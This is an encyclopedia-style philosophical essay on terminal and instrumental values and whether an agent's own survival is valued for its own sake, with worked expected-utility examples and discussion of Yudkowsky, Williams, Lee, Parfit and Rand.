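# Terminal and Instrumental Values and the Worth of an Agent's Own Life

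## Ends, means and the utility function

In decision theory and the philosophy of value, a terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something an agent wants because it helps bring about something else. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, usually a person but possibly an animal or a machine. Money and a driving licence are instrumental values for nearly everyone. Pleasure is a common candidate for a terminal value, and philosophers since Plato have argued about what else qualifies.

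An agent's own survival is hard to classify as an end or a means. People must be alive to do almost anything they want to do, so survival would be very valuable even to someone who did not value it for its own sake. Many people also seem to want to go on living apart from any project. Some philosophers hold that staying alive is valuable only for what it makes possible. Others count life itself among the ends, and the followers of Epicurus (341–271 BC) deny that death harms the person who dies. Comparing these views requires an account of how means get their value from ends, and decision theory has a fairly exact one.

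### From car keys to chocolate

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, describes someone who wants chocolate. They plan to drive to a supermarket a mile away that has some, so they pocket their car keys. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop. They no longer have any reason to drive there, open the car door or carry the keys, so they order a chocolate pizza instead. They still want chocolate, but each of those steps was worth taking only while they believed the supermarket had some.

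English blurs the difference, because people "want" to save a sister's life and also "want" to give her penicillin. Yudkowsky first tries defining instrumental values as the ones that depend on expected consequences. That fails. If saving his sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would withhold the penicillin, and yet it would be odd to conclude that he had only ever valued her life as a means. So he gives up on English and sets out a small decision system with four parts:

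- a list of possible outcomes (sister lives, sister dies);
- a list of possible actions (give penicillin, don't);
- a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it (1 if she lives, 0 if she dies);
- a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome under each action (she lives with probability 0.9 with penicillin, 0.3 without).

From these the agent works out the expected utility of each action, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

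EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3, so the agent gives penicillin. The agent has to compute these expected utilities of actions from the utilities of outcomes, which are an input.

Confusing the two can make a bad argument look sound. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who claims that everybody is selfish and that a mother helps her son only for the happiness it brings her. When asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the way of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have attached the most importance to that choice. But this means only that the act had the highest expected utility for her, which is true of any act such an agent chooses. It doesn't show which outcomes she ranked highly. If she had cared only about her own future states of mind, she would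 probably have stayed on the pavement. Her choice is consistent with expected utility theory because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, a person can prefer sacrificing his own life to letting his child die.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. In the same entry's example, there is a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry with an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without one has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no decision, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. A statement that someone's life is "worth 7" therefore means nothing until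 we know what else is on the scale.

### How value passes back along a chain

Suppose that eating chocolate has utility 10, that going without has utility 0, and that an agent can get chocolate only by reaching the shop, which requires the keys. At the shop, the chance of getting chocolate is 0.8, so being at the shop is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. With the keys in hand, the chance of reaching the shop is 0.9, so having the keys is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. After the radio bulletin, the chance of getting chocolate at the shop falls to 0, so being at the shop and having the keys are both worth 0, but eating chocolate still has utility 10. Calculating the value of a means from the ends it affects is called propagation.

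Now add the pizza service, which delivers chocolate with probability 0.5 to anyone who stays at home or fails to reach the shop. Being at the shop still gives an expected utility of 8, but staying at home gives 5, so being at the shop is worth only 3 more, and having the keys is worth only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The value of a means depends on how much it improves on what would happen without it, so an end can matter enormously to an agent and still give very little value to a particular means if the end would probably come about anyway.

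Adding up the values along the chain would also be a mistake. Keys at 7.2, shop at 8 and chocolate at 10 do not make 25.2, since there is only one bar of chocolate to eat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes a chain in which A is good because of B, B because of C, and so on to Z, and concludes that only Z contributes any value to the world. It also illustrates double counting with three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30. Together they are worth 60, but counting each pair as a further part gives 180. The same error is easy to make with lives. If we have already counted the worth of the book someone will write, we should not add the worth of her being alive to write it.

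Yudkowsky's bare system has no instrumental values, because actions lead straight to outcomes. Instrumental values appear only when one adds the causal steps in between, and he regards them as a planning shortcut, to be dropped whenever the usual connection fails. Someone who needs to get into a car does not rip the door off with a steam shovel, although that would achieve the goal of getting in. Nor does an agent need a separate terminal value for each thing it reliably has to do. A creature that cared only about spreading its genes would still eat, because starved creatures have few descendants, though Yudkowsky mentions people who think it would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake. An agent can likewise take care to stay alive without placing any terminal value on survival.

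### Two distinctions that are easy to merge

Christine Korsgaard thinks philosophers conflate two contrasts when they treat "instrumental" as the opposite of "intrinsic", as they often do. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard (2012) separates final from instrumental goods and intrinsic from extrinsic ones. The first contrast is whether people value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else. The second is whether its value comes from the thing itself or from some other source. In her example, people may treasure a gorgeously enamelled frying pan for its own sake, though its value comes from the role it plays in their lives, so it is a final good whose value is extrinsic. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) agree with her in *A Distinction in Value*. Philosophers who follow W. D. Ross would answer that if anything here is good for its own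 sake, it is the fact that the pan plays this role, and the pan is good only through its relation to that fact.

In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) accepts the separation but finds gaps in it. A man who values his wedding ring because of his marriage values it neither for its own sake nor for its effects. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anybody knew about it, so being useful is also a way of having value.

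A utility function represents only how an agent values things. A terminal value in the decision theorist's sense is therefore a final value in Korsgaard's, and calling a value terminal doesn't imply that the thing deserves to be valued that way. Langton's miser foolishly values money for its own sake. Similarly, a woman could consistently want her life for its own sake while believing that all its goodness comes from her ties to other people. So even if life has no value "in itself", it doesn't follow that she wants it merely as a means.

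### Is being alive a means?

Having the car keys comes before getting the chocolate and helps to cause it. For most of what people live for, being alive is more a condition than a cause. Hearing a concert, for example, happens within the listener's life.

Schmidtz's *Choosing Ends* distinguishes final, instrumental and constitutive ends. Suppose someone sets out to run two miles. If he wants to run for its own sake, the run is a final end. If he wants to be healthy, it is an instrumental end. If he wants some aerobic exercise, it is a constitutive end, because the run is itself the exercise rather than a means to it. These can overlap, since he may both enjoy the run for itself and do it for his heart. Survival can likewise be terminal and instrumental at once.

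Schmidtz's example of the runner fits life imperfectly, because the runner could exercise on a stationary bicycle instead, whereas nobody can have experiences without being alive. The comparison still helps to separate two ways in which the things people value depend on their survival. A parent's survival helps to cause a child to be fed and educated, but other people might do that if the parent died. Nobody else could have the parent's own experience of watching the child grow up. The derived value of a life has to include both kinds of dependence, since an account limited to causes would leave out much of what people would lose by dying.

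Schmidtz also observes that a thing can be a means without being a goal. If Bob needs a car to get to a concert and already owns one, the car is a means of getting there, but acquiring a car is not one of his goals. Survival is much the same for a healthy person on an ordinary day. She may never think about it, even though all her plans depend on it.

### The total value of life

We can now apply the calculation to survival itself. The total value of an agent's life is its expected utility if it lives minus its expected utility if it dies:

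total value of life = EU(I live) − EU(I die)

The second term covers everything the agent cares about in a world that goes on without it, including any utility assigned to being dead. What that utility should be is a separate question. Adding a constant to every utility does not change the difference.

Living is not exactly an action, so the probabilities must be chosen carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes evidential decision theory, which uses the probability of an outcome given the news that one has done something, from causal decision theory, which uses the effects of doing it. The causal reading is the right one here because learning that one will be alive in thirty years is evidence that wars and epidemics will be less severe, but one's survival does not make them less severe.

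Take a novelist with a young child, and suppose her utilities simply add up:

| What she values | Utility | Probability if she lives | Probability if she dies | Adds to the value of her life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her child thrives | 10 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2 |
| She finishes her novel | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Being alive as such | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Her expected utility is 14 if she lives and 7 if she dies, so the total value of her life is 7, of which 2 is terminal and 5 is derived from everything she values other than survival itself. She values the child more than the novel, but the novel adds more to the value of her life, because the child would probably be all right without her and the novel would not get written. If she fell ill and a treatment raised her chance of surviving from 0.3 to 0.9, as the penicillin did for Yudkowsky's sister, it would be worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 to her, assuming it affected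 nothing else she cared about. The total can also be negative, as it is for the mother in front of the truck, whose expected utility is lower if she lives because the child then dies.

The simple addition is a contestable assumption. G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Someone might want to be alive for its own sake, but only as long as she is not in agony, or only while she has something to do. Korsgaard allows for a similar pattern when she writes of luxurious instruments that people value for their own sakes on condition that they are useful. For someone who values life this way, the terminal part has no fixed size, and there may be no uncontroversial way to divide the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on the rivals to expected utility theory, lists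 wider problems for the theory: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

A more practical confusion can come from how outcomes are described. In the theory, outcomes are what an agent prefers non-instrumentally, so a full description should specify everything the agent cares about. "I survive" specifies very little of this. It covers futures in which the novel gets finished and futures in which it doesn't, and the novelist's 14 for it is an average over all of them. (Yudkowsky's "sister lives: 1" is the same kind of average.) This is harmless for making decisions, because the coarse numbers give the same expected utilities as the detailed ones. But a table with only two entries, 14 for surviving and 7 for dying, looks just like the utility function of someone who values bare survival 7 above death and cares about nothing else.

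New information can reveal the difference. Suppose the novelist finds an excellent guardian, so that her child's chances would be 0.9 whether she lived or died. Her expected utility if she dies rises from 7 to 9, and the total value of her life falls from 7 to 5, though she wants the same things as before. For the person who cared only about survival, the total value of life would still be 7.

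## The view that staying alive has only derived value

The novelist gave being alive as such a utility of 2. Some philosophers think this number should be 0 for everyone, so that her life would be worth only the 5 that comes from her child and her book. On this view, a life can still have enormous value, but all of it is derived.

Raz (2001), in *The value of staying alive*, defends a version of this view on which a life gets its value from its content, meaning the person's activities, relationships and experiences. Life is a precondition of these goods, and it is normally good for people because it normally contains some, but it is not good unconditionally or in itself. The value of living longer therefore depends on what the extra time would contain, or perhaps, Raz adds, on what it is reasonable to expect it to contain. These differ when, for example, a patient has an operation in the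 hope of ten good years and gets ten wretched ones. She chose reasonably, even though living longer turned out badly for her. Expected utility fits the second reading, because agents have to choose before they know the outcome.

The fact that life is a precondition of other goods doesn't prove that it has only derived value. Health is a precondition of many pleasures, and many people would say it is also good in itself. To show that life has no value of its own, one has to consider what remains of a life when everything else of value is gone.

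### A life with nothing in it

AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, has an informal version of this test. The reader tries to imagine just being alive and considers whether that is a good state to be in. Anyone tempted to say yes will probably mention pleasures they might have or goals they could pursue. This suggests that being alive has only derived value, but perhaps people mention those things only because bare existence is so hard to picture.

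Lee's argument in *The Neutrality of Life* is more exact. Lee divides the value of a life into the value of the goods and bads it contains and the value of life itself. Thomas Nagel thought life itself had positive value, so a life could be worth living even if the bad in it somewhat outweighed the good. Lee asks how this extra value would depend on the length of the life, and argues that every plausible answer has unacceptable implications.

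Suppose the bonus is a fixed amount per year. An empty life would contain only neutral experience, with no pleasure, pain, desire, knowledge or friendship. If it went on for ever, its total bonus would be infinite, so it would be better than an excellent life of 999,999,999,999,999 years, yet hardly anyone would choose the empty life.

Suppose instead that every life gets the same bonus, regardless of its length. To make even a mildly bad life of 73 years worth living, the bonus has to outweigh 73 years of badness. A one-minute life would then be worth living even if it contained almost as much badness in total, which would make it roughly 38 million times as bad per minute.

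A compromise is to let the bonus rise with length towards a ceiling c:

bonus = c × t / (t + n)

Here t is the length of the life in years and n is the number of years it takes to earn half of c. Lee sets n at 73, so a life of 73 years gets a bonus of c/2, a life of one year gets c/74, and an endless life gets c. If the bonus makes a bad life of 73 years only just worth living, the contents of that life must be worth almost −c/2. An equally good life of the same length has contents worth almost c/2, so its total, including the bonus, is slightly less than the c that an endless empty life gets. A one-year life could have contents worth almost −c/74 and still be worth living, although it is nearly twice as bad per year as the 73-year bad life (c/74 against c/146). A larger n increases the endless empty life's advantage over the good 73-year life, and a smaller n makes even worse short lives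 worth living.

Defenders of the bonus can avoid these results, but only by giving up much of the original idea. If they say that the bonus grows only with the amount of good in a life, Lee asks why the credit should go to life and not to the goods. If they say that any pain, even a pinprick, outweighs any amount of mere life, the bonus would almost never matter. Lee admits that the results are less counterintuitive if the bonus is tiny. The argument therefore counts mainly against a large value for life itself, and someone who thinks bare life is worth a little can accept most of it.

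It also concerns what makes a life good for the person living it, but a person might want to go on existing without believing that it does her any good. She might even prefer an endless, bland existence to paradise. Lee could call this preference foolish, but it is consistent.

### Desires that give a reason to go on

Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, approached the question through people's desires. Gorman's *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* draws on two of his essays, *The Makropulos Case* (1973) and *Persons, Character, and Morality* (1981). Williams calls desires conditional if people have them only on the assumption that they will be alive. Someone may want food whenever she is hungry, or relief when she is in pain, but neither desire gives her a reason to stay alive, since the dead are not hungry or in pain. In Gorman's example, a person's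 desire to go on wearing youthful clothes if she lives into her nineties gives her no reason to live that long.

Categorical desires don't depend on one's being alive in this way, so they can give a reason to go on living. People may want to see their children grow up, to travel the world or to finish a book. Williams argues that people must have some desires like this. He imagines someone who foresees some great evil and rationally considers whether to go on living. If he decides to go on, some desire has moved him, and it can't be one he has only on the assumption that he will be alive, because that is what he is deciding. The desire may be vague, and it needn't be for a single grand project. Williams thinks most people have a network of projects, and that someone who loses one may be kept going by others, or by "the mere hope of other things".

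Numbers make the distinction clearer. Suppose each desire has three utilities: one if the agent lives and gets what it wants, one if it lives and doesn't get it, and one if it is dead, which can be 0 for now. Suppose also that an agent that lives has a 0.8 chance of getting what it wants.

| Desire | Alive, gets it | Alive, doesn't get it | Dead | Adds to the value of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
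| To be free of pain | 0 | −5 | 0 | −1 |
| To hear great music | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| To eat well | 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The wish to be free of pain is purely conditional, meaning that it applies only if the person stays alive. Even certain relief would add nothing to the value of living, and any risk of pain makes the wish's contribution to that value negative. The wish to hear music is categorical, because death would prevent the person from hearing it just as deafness would.

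A common objection is that the line between conditional and categorical desires is hard to draw, and the wish to eat well seems to be a mixture of the two. Gorman treats eating when hungry as a conditional desire, but teaching notes from Pomona College list enjoying a meal among the things people want to be alive for. Both seem right, since the same person can want to be rid of her hunger and also look forward to dinner. *Williams on immortality*, another set of Pomona notes, uses a different test, which is whether a desire could be satisfied just as well by getting rid of it. Categorical desires could be satisfied only by achieving their aim. The lecturer's example is two-year-olds who either try very hard to win or refuse to play. They want to avoid the frustration of losing, so not playing suits them fine, whereas it would not satisfy someone who badly wanted to win.

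Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, give the desires for water and oxygen as typical conditional desires, which introduces a different ambiguity. They say that people normally want oxygen because they want to stay alive and need it to do so. The desire for oxygen is therefore instrumental, because it comes from a prior wish to live, unlike the wish for a pain to stop.

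A father's wish that his daughter thrive doesn't depend on his being alive, but it gives him a reason to live only if his survival improves her chances. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* points out that the projects that, according to Williams, give people a reason to live can be altruistic, and can even require self-sacrifice. A desire that doesn't depend on one's own survival can therefore be a reason to give up one's life.

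These problems don't defeat the view, because the calculation needs only the difference that living makes to each desire. Desires don't have to divide neatly into two kinds, and a mixed one can have a mixed row in the table.

A more serious problem for anyone who uses Williams to show that survival has only derived value is that a plain wish to go on living fits his definition of a categorical desire. The wish doesn't depend on the assumption that one will be alive, and it could settle the question for the man deciding whether to go on living. Williams shows that something beyond conditional desires must move this man, but not that it must be a project, a person or a pleasure.

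### The Makropulos argument

*The Makropulos Case* comes closer to the question of bare survival. Its title comes from a play by Karel Čapek in which an elixir has kept the heroine, Elina Makropulos, at the age of 42 for 300 years. Everything has become joyless to her, so she stops taking the elixir and dies. Williams thinks her choice was reasonable and that anyone who lived long enough would reach the same point.

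*Immortal Curiosity* (Tanyi and Karlander 2013) presents Bernard Williams's reasoning as a dilemma about character, meaning the categorical desires that make someone the sort of person she is. If her character never changes, only a limited range of experiences will be worth having for her, and eventually she will have had them all and be bored. If it changes so much that she acquires entirely new desires, she won't be bored, but she has no reason now to look forward to that life, because it contains nothing she now wants to live for.

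Critics have attacked both halves. Pereira and Timmerman describe the suggestion that some desires can never be exhausted, such as the desire to read every novel in the world, because people keep writing more. John Martin Fischer thinks that some pleasures, like hearing a favourite song, can be repeated indefinitely if they are spaced out. Shelly Kagan is doubtful, and imagines someone who has seen billions of incredible works of art and can always find more, but none that feel fresh. Christopher Belshaw replies that people forget, and that being bored by a twentieth *Hamlet* depends on remembering the other nineteen. Tanyi and Karlander answer that Williams overlooked curiosity.

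As for changes of character, Sophie-Grace Chappell observes that projects can overlap like the threads of a rope, so someone might replace all of them over a thousand years without any sudden break. David Benatar thinks Williams's argument proves too much, because small children have none of the categorical desires they will have at forty but surely have reason to live to that age. However, a case from Jeff McMahan supports Williams. A twenty-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A cure would give her about sixty happy years but transform her tastes, friendships and plans. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate over the cure or refuse it.

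Gorman concludes that the outcome depends on individual psychology. A painter who wants to surpass her best picture can want to do so again as soon as she succeeds, and someone who wants to do one good deed a day is unlikely to run out of good deeds to do. But nobody has lived long enough to know whether such a desire would last forever. If an irrevocable elixir offers either infinite boredom, worth −∞, or infinite engagement, worth +∞, its expected utility is undefined and can't be compared with the finite value of an ordinary life. Gorman advises caution. Elina's elixir was safer because she could stop taking it. This gave it option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

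For the value of survival itself, it matters less whether everyone would end up like Elina than what to say about her once she has. If staying alive had terminal value for her, she would have had some reason to continue even after her projects ran out. Her decision nevertheless seems reasonable, which is some support for the derived view. But she was also miserable, and endless misery could outweigh a modest terminal value. (Boredom alone might not be enough. Thaddeus Metz argues that Mother Teresa's life would have been significant even if her work had bored her at every moment, because of the people she helped.)

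A better test of the derived view would be someone who has nothing to live for but isn't suffering. Gorman mentions such a person, Stephen Finlay's Eternally Sleeping Beauty, who has no memory of ever being awake and has formed no categorical desires. Gorman uses her to show that lacking such desires is not the same as being bored. The derived view implies that she has no reason to prefer sleeping forever to dying. The Makropulos argument can't establish this, because one premise of Gorman's reconstruction is that a person who pursues no categorical desires has no reason to live. Lee's argument about the empty life doesn't start from that premise, so it is better evidence.

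### What death takes away

Benatar's small children are also a problem for the idea that death is bad because it thwarts categorical desires. The usual alternative is the deprivation account, on which death is bad for someone to the extent that it takes away a better life they would have had:

badness of a death = value of the life the person would have had − value of the life they did have

If each good year is worth 1, a woman who dies at 30 but would otherwise have had fifty more good years loses 50. A baby who dies loses more, whatever it wants. If the woman's remaining years would have been bad on the whole, she loses no net good by dying, so death isn't bad for her.

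In *Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views*, Timmerman (2015) reports that nearly everyone who thinks death can be bad for the person who dies accepts an account of this kind. He raises two objections to the rival view based on thwarted desires. First, that view implies that after someone has died a bad death, it is not bad for her if nobody resuscitates her, presumably because her death has already thwarted her desires. Second, it can't explain why it is sometimes good to prevent a person from coming into existence or from continuing to exist. A future of nothing but agony seems bad because of the agony, whether or not it thwarts any categorical desire.

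The deprivation account is about what is bad for the person who dies, which The Philosophers' Magazine's *Why Lament a Bad Death?* separates from the harm to everyone else. The total value of life is broader and, for the novelist, includes the 2 that comes from her child's better prospects if she lives. But Bradley (2009) argues in *Well-Being and Death* that pleasure is what makes a life go well, and on that view her child's fate after her death is not part of her own loss, however much she cares about it. The total value of life is also estimated beforehand from probabilities, while the deprivation account compares what happened with what would have happened instead.

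The deprivation account is widely accepted, but its supporters need not hold the derived view. On this account, death is bad because of the good life it takes away, which leaves open what makes a life good. Noonan, in *The Life-Value of Death*, quotes Nagel's phrase for what is lost, "whatever good there is in living", and takes it to refer to experiences, relationships and creative activity that people enjoy. Nagel would have added the positive value of experience as such. The two can agree that death is a deprivation and still disagree about whether people who die lose anything beyond the contents of their lives.

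### Concern for one's own future

Some people accept this account of goods and desires but still feel that it leaves something out. They want tomorrow's good things to happen to them, not just to someone. This special concern for oneself might look like valuing one's own continued existence terminally.

In *The Importance of Being Identical*, Perry (1976) derives people's special concern for their own future from their projects. A novelist with a child has good reason to care what happens to the woman who wakes up in her bed tomorrow, because that woman will have her plans, memories and habits, and so is far more likely than anyone else to finish the book and look after the child. It matters that this woman will be the novelist because she can be relied on to do that work. If somebody else could take over all the projects, most of the reason for special concern would carry over to that person.

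Derek Parfit also thought that personal identity has only derived importance, but he derived it from psychological continuity and connectedness (Parfit 1976, *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*). These are the links of memory, intention and character between a person now and a person later. He considers cases in which one person divides into two. If each of the two remembers her life and shares her character, she is psychologically continuous with both. She can't be identical to both, because they are two different people. If she would still have everything she wanted from survival, she didn't want identity for its own sake.

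*The practical importance of personal identity* proposes another explanation, that people have special concern for themselves because they have direct control only over themselves. Ordinarily, a person can move only herself by deciding to. These proposals differ on who could stand in for her. On Perry's view, anyone reliable enough might be an adequate substitute, whereas on Parfit's, a stranger who merely finished her book would not be.

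Pain is the hardest case for Perry's account. Suppose someone learns that tomorrow she will lose her memory and all her projects, and will then be in agony. She would probably be terrified, even though tomorrow's sufferer will do nothing for any of her projects. Counting the avoidance of her own pain as one of those projects would put self-concern among the ends it was supposed to be derived from. Even if Perry is wrong about self-concern in general, it doesn't follow that survival has terminal value. A wish not to be in agony is a conditional desire, and it gives her no reason to be alive tomorrow.

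### An agent with a successor

An agent that cared only about a goal, and not at all about who achieved it, would value its life in a rather stark way. Suppose achieving the goal has utility 100 and failing has 0. The goal succeeds with probability 0.6 if the agent lives and 0.5 if it dies. The derived value of its life is then

100 × 0.6 − 100 × 0.5 = 10

Now suppose an equally able successor is available, so that the goal would succeed with probability 0.6 whether or not the agent survives. The derived value of the agent's life falls to 0, much as the value of the novelist's life fell when she found a guardian for her child. If a better successor would raise the chance to 0.7, the value becomes −10, and the agent would serve its goal better by letting the successor take over. Instrumental convergence is a separate thesis about how often goals favour survival. It holds that agents with very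 different ends tend to want some of the same means.

People usually have more at stake than this. Suppose the agent also expects to enjoy its future. The enjoyment has utility 20, and if the agent lives it will get it with probability 0.9, whether or not the goal succeeds. If it dies, it gets none. This adds 20 × 0.9 = 18 to the value of its life:

| Who takes over if the agent dies | Chance of success if it dies | Value of its life from the goal alone | Value with its own enjoyment added |
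|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 0.5 | 10 | 28 |
| An equally able successor | 0.6 | 0 | 18 |
| A better successor | 0.7 | −10 | 8 |

The agent now has reason to live in all three cases. Dying would be better by the agent's own values only if a successor raised the chance of success above 0.78. The extra 18 is still derived value, because it comes from the enjoyment the agent expects and would be zero if the agent expected none.

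The value of the agent's life also depends heavily on how one describes the goal. Someone else can achieve the goal "that the book gets written", but not the goal "that I write the book". If the goal worth 100 is of the second sort, its chance of success is 0 when the agent dies, and it contributes 60 to the value of the agent's life however capable the successor is. Much of what people care about is of this second sort, including a parent's wish to watch a child grow up.

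### Are people tools of their goals?

Many readers will dislike the row in which an equally able successor reduces the value of a life to 0. It seems to turn a person into a tool for her own goals, to be kept while useful and replaced when something better is available.

The natural reply is that a person's own wellbeing is among her ends. The 0 appeared because the example included only one impersonal goal, and it went away when the agent's enjoyment was added. Raz (2004), in *The role of well-being*, strengthens this reply by treating wellbeing as more than pleasant experience. On his account, it consists in the wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals. A successor can finish a scientist's experiment, but that doesn't make the scientist's own pursuit of it successful, and nobody can take over her friendships. If she cares about her wellbeing in this sense,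 no successor could replace most of what she would lose by dying.

The derived view is a claim about why an agent's survival matters to her, so it does not imply that other people may treat her as a tool. Her friends may love her for her own sake, and others may owe her respect, even if she wants to live only for the sake of her work and her family. A surgeon can think that his patient matters without thinking that bare survival is good.

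This reply works only for agents that value their own wellbeing and can achieve it. If an agent is indifferent to its own wellbeing and has an equally able successor, its life has no derived value. This is also true if its future holds neither good nor bad and its goals will fare the same without it. On the derived view, such an agent has no reason to prefer living to dying. Anyone who thinks it does must be counting life itself among its ends.

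## The view that one's own life is an end in itself

Philosophers who count life among the ends give very different reasons for it. Ayn Rand (1905–1982), the Russian-born American novelist who founded the philosophy of Objectivism, made the boldest claim. She held that a person's own life is the only thing worth having for its own sake, and that friendship, knowledge and everything else are good for a person only so far as they further that life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) observes that few professional philosophers have taken her work seriously. But her argument is worth examining because it tries to derive the value of life from the mere fact that someone values anything at all.

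### Can only living things have values?

The Ayn Rand Institute's *Ultimate Value* quotes her definition of an ultimate value as the final goal to which all lesser goals are means. Her route from there to life, as Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, reconstructs it, goes roughly like this:

1. A value is whatever someone acts to gain or keep. When a cat chases a mouse, catching the mouse is a value for the cat and getting away is a value for the mouse.
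2. Only living things pursue goals, so only living things have values.
3. Living things die unless they act to stay alive, so they need values.
4. Something must be worth having for its own sake, because a chain of means that never reached an end would give nobody a reason to do anything.
5. Life is that end. Organisms keep it going by constant action, and it serves nothing further.

Rand supports the link between life and value by imagining an immortal, indestructible robot that moves and acts but that nothing can affect. She argues that it would have nothing to gain or lose, so it could have no values.

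Robert Nozick, an American political philosopher, replied in "On the Randian Argument" (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he objected that the example assumes the point at issue, that a non-living thing can't be harmed. Real robots can suffer damage, sometimes through their own failures, so one could say that they have values too. Moen describes two other robots. The first can be destroyed and can act to protect itself, but it feels nothing, and Moen thinks its survival would not matter to it. The second can never cease to exist but has the full range of human emotions, and it would be very sad if its house burned down. This second robot seems to have a reason not to burn its house down, although its life is never at stake.

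The unfeeling robot is the less convincing of the two examples. If it ranks outcomes and acts on the ranking, it has a utility function in the decision theorist's sense, even if nothing feels good or bad to it. But the robot with the house is enough to break the link Rand needs between having values and being able to die.

Even if Rand is right that only living things have values, it doesn't follow that life is what they value. A firefighter can't put out fires unless there are fires, but that doesn't make fires one of her ends. Moen concludes that the argument shows only that values presuppose life. In decision theory, being alive may be a condition of having a utility function, but that doesn't determine the utilities it assigns. A mother who pushes her son out of the way of a truck is alive when she ranks the outcomes, and her highest-ranked outcome is one in which he lives and she dies.

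Objectivists have tried to close this gap. Nathaniel Branden, Rand's associate, argued that people contradict themselves if they value anything without holding life as the standard of value. Moen grants, for the sake of argument, that everyone who acts must value life to some extent. A hedonist, who holds that pleasure is the ultimate value, can agree, since the dead have no pleasures. She may love life passionately for the pleasure it brings. She does not choose death by putting pleasure first, just as Rand did not choose pain by putting life first.

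The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reply on Rand's behalf, which is that any other ultimate end would lead to death if someone pursued it consistently. This seems false as a general prediction, since Kantians and utilitarians, as Moen remarks, appear to stay alive. Even where it is true, it will worry only people who already put their own survival first, and the mother makes her choice knowing that she will die.

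A 1977 letter to Nozick, available on the Objectivist website Check Your Premises, responds to his challenge to supply the missing steps by arguing that to be a value is to be favourable to life. That would make Rand's conclusion true by definition. But the mother could then accept that her son's survival is not a "value" for her in this sense and still want it more than her own.

Michael Huemer's *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* argues that Rand's first premise begs the question against people who believe in absolute value, meaning value that is not value *for* anyone. The philosopher G. E. Moore, for example, thought that a beautiful world would be good even if nobody was there to enjoy it. Rand thought that talk of such value made no sense. One can reject her conclusion without agreeing with Moore, however, because the mother's preference is a problem for Rand even if all value is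 value for somebody.

### Longer lives and better ones

Moen shows that a person whose only terminal value was survival would make strange choices. She would have no reason to pay $5 for an anaesthetic before an operation that would go equally well without it, since the agony would not shorten her life. If she had to be executed, and longer survival counted for more, she would choose crucifixion, which takes two days, over lethal injection, which takes ten minutes. And if she had two good years left, she would give up 75% of her salary and live with constant nausea for a medicine that added two or three months.

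Rand did not want these results. She wrote that the standard is survival "qua man", meaning the survival of a rational being over a whole lifespan, and she clearly had in mind a life with achievement and happiness in it. Moen thinks the phrase shifts in meaning. Human beings must live in a way that suits human nature to stay alive at all. But it is a further claim that some of the lives humans can manage to live are better than others, and if life is the measure of all value, it's hard to see what could make them better.

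Her account of self-sacrifice has a similar problem. In the Ayn Rand Institute's *The Ethics of Emergencies*, Rand allows a person to die for someone he loves, for the selfish reason that life without her could be unbearable. But if an unbearable life is not worth keeping, the value of survival depends on something other than survival. The reason also seems wrong for the mother who dies saving her son. If she had a pill that would remove all her grief at his death, she could avoid an unbearable life without saving him, but most parents would still die to save their child.

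Moen's own solution relies on Rand's distinction between a purpose and a standard. The purpose of living is happiness, but people should use life as the standard for choosing their actions. On Rand's account, happiness is a poor standard because it comes from achieving what one values, so someone who picks his values by asking what makes him happy is only consulting the values he already has. Moen thinks it plausible that people who aim at life end up happier, but he leaves the question to psychology.

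This keeps Rand's words but gives up her main claim, because life is now valuable for the happiness it brings, which is a version of the derived view. Moen makes this dependence explicit by holding that choosing to live is rational if and only if the agent has reason to expect more happiness than unhappiness. This condition is too narrow because it excludes everything the agent cares about besides her own happiness. It implies that the mother's sacrifice was irrational if, had she lived, she would have recovered from her grief and had thirty good years.

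### A condition of every choice

Rand argued that because people must be alive to value anything, life is what they value. One can accept the premise without the conclusion. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* comes close to this. Piper, who works in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, draws an agent's preferences as a branching diagram of choices and adds what she calls a highest-order disposition to literal self-preservation. No branch leads into it, because the agent never chooses it, and no branch leads out of it, because it doesn't produce any particular choice. Every choice presupposes this disposition and must satisfy it as a constraint. An agent's preferences have to be consistent with it, but it doesn't have to be consistent with them.

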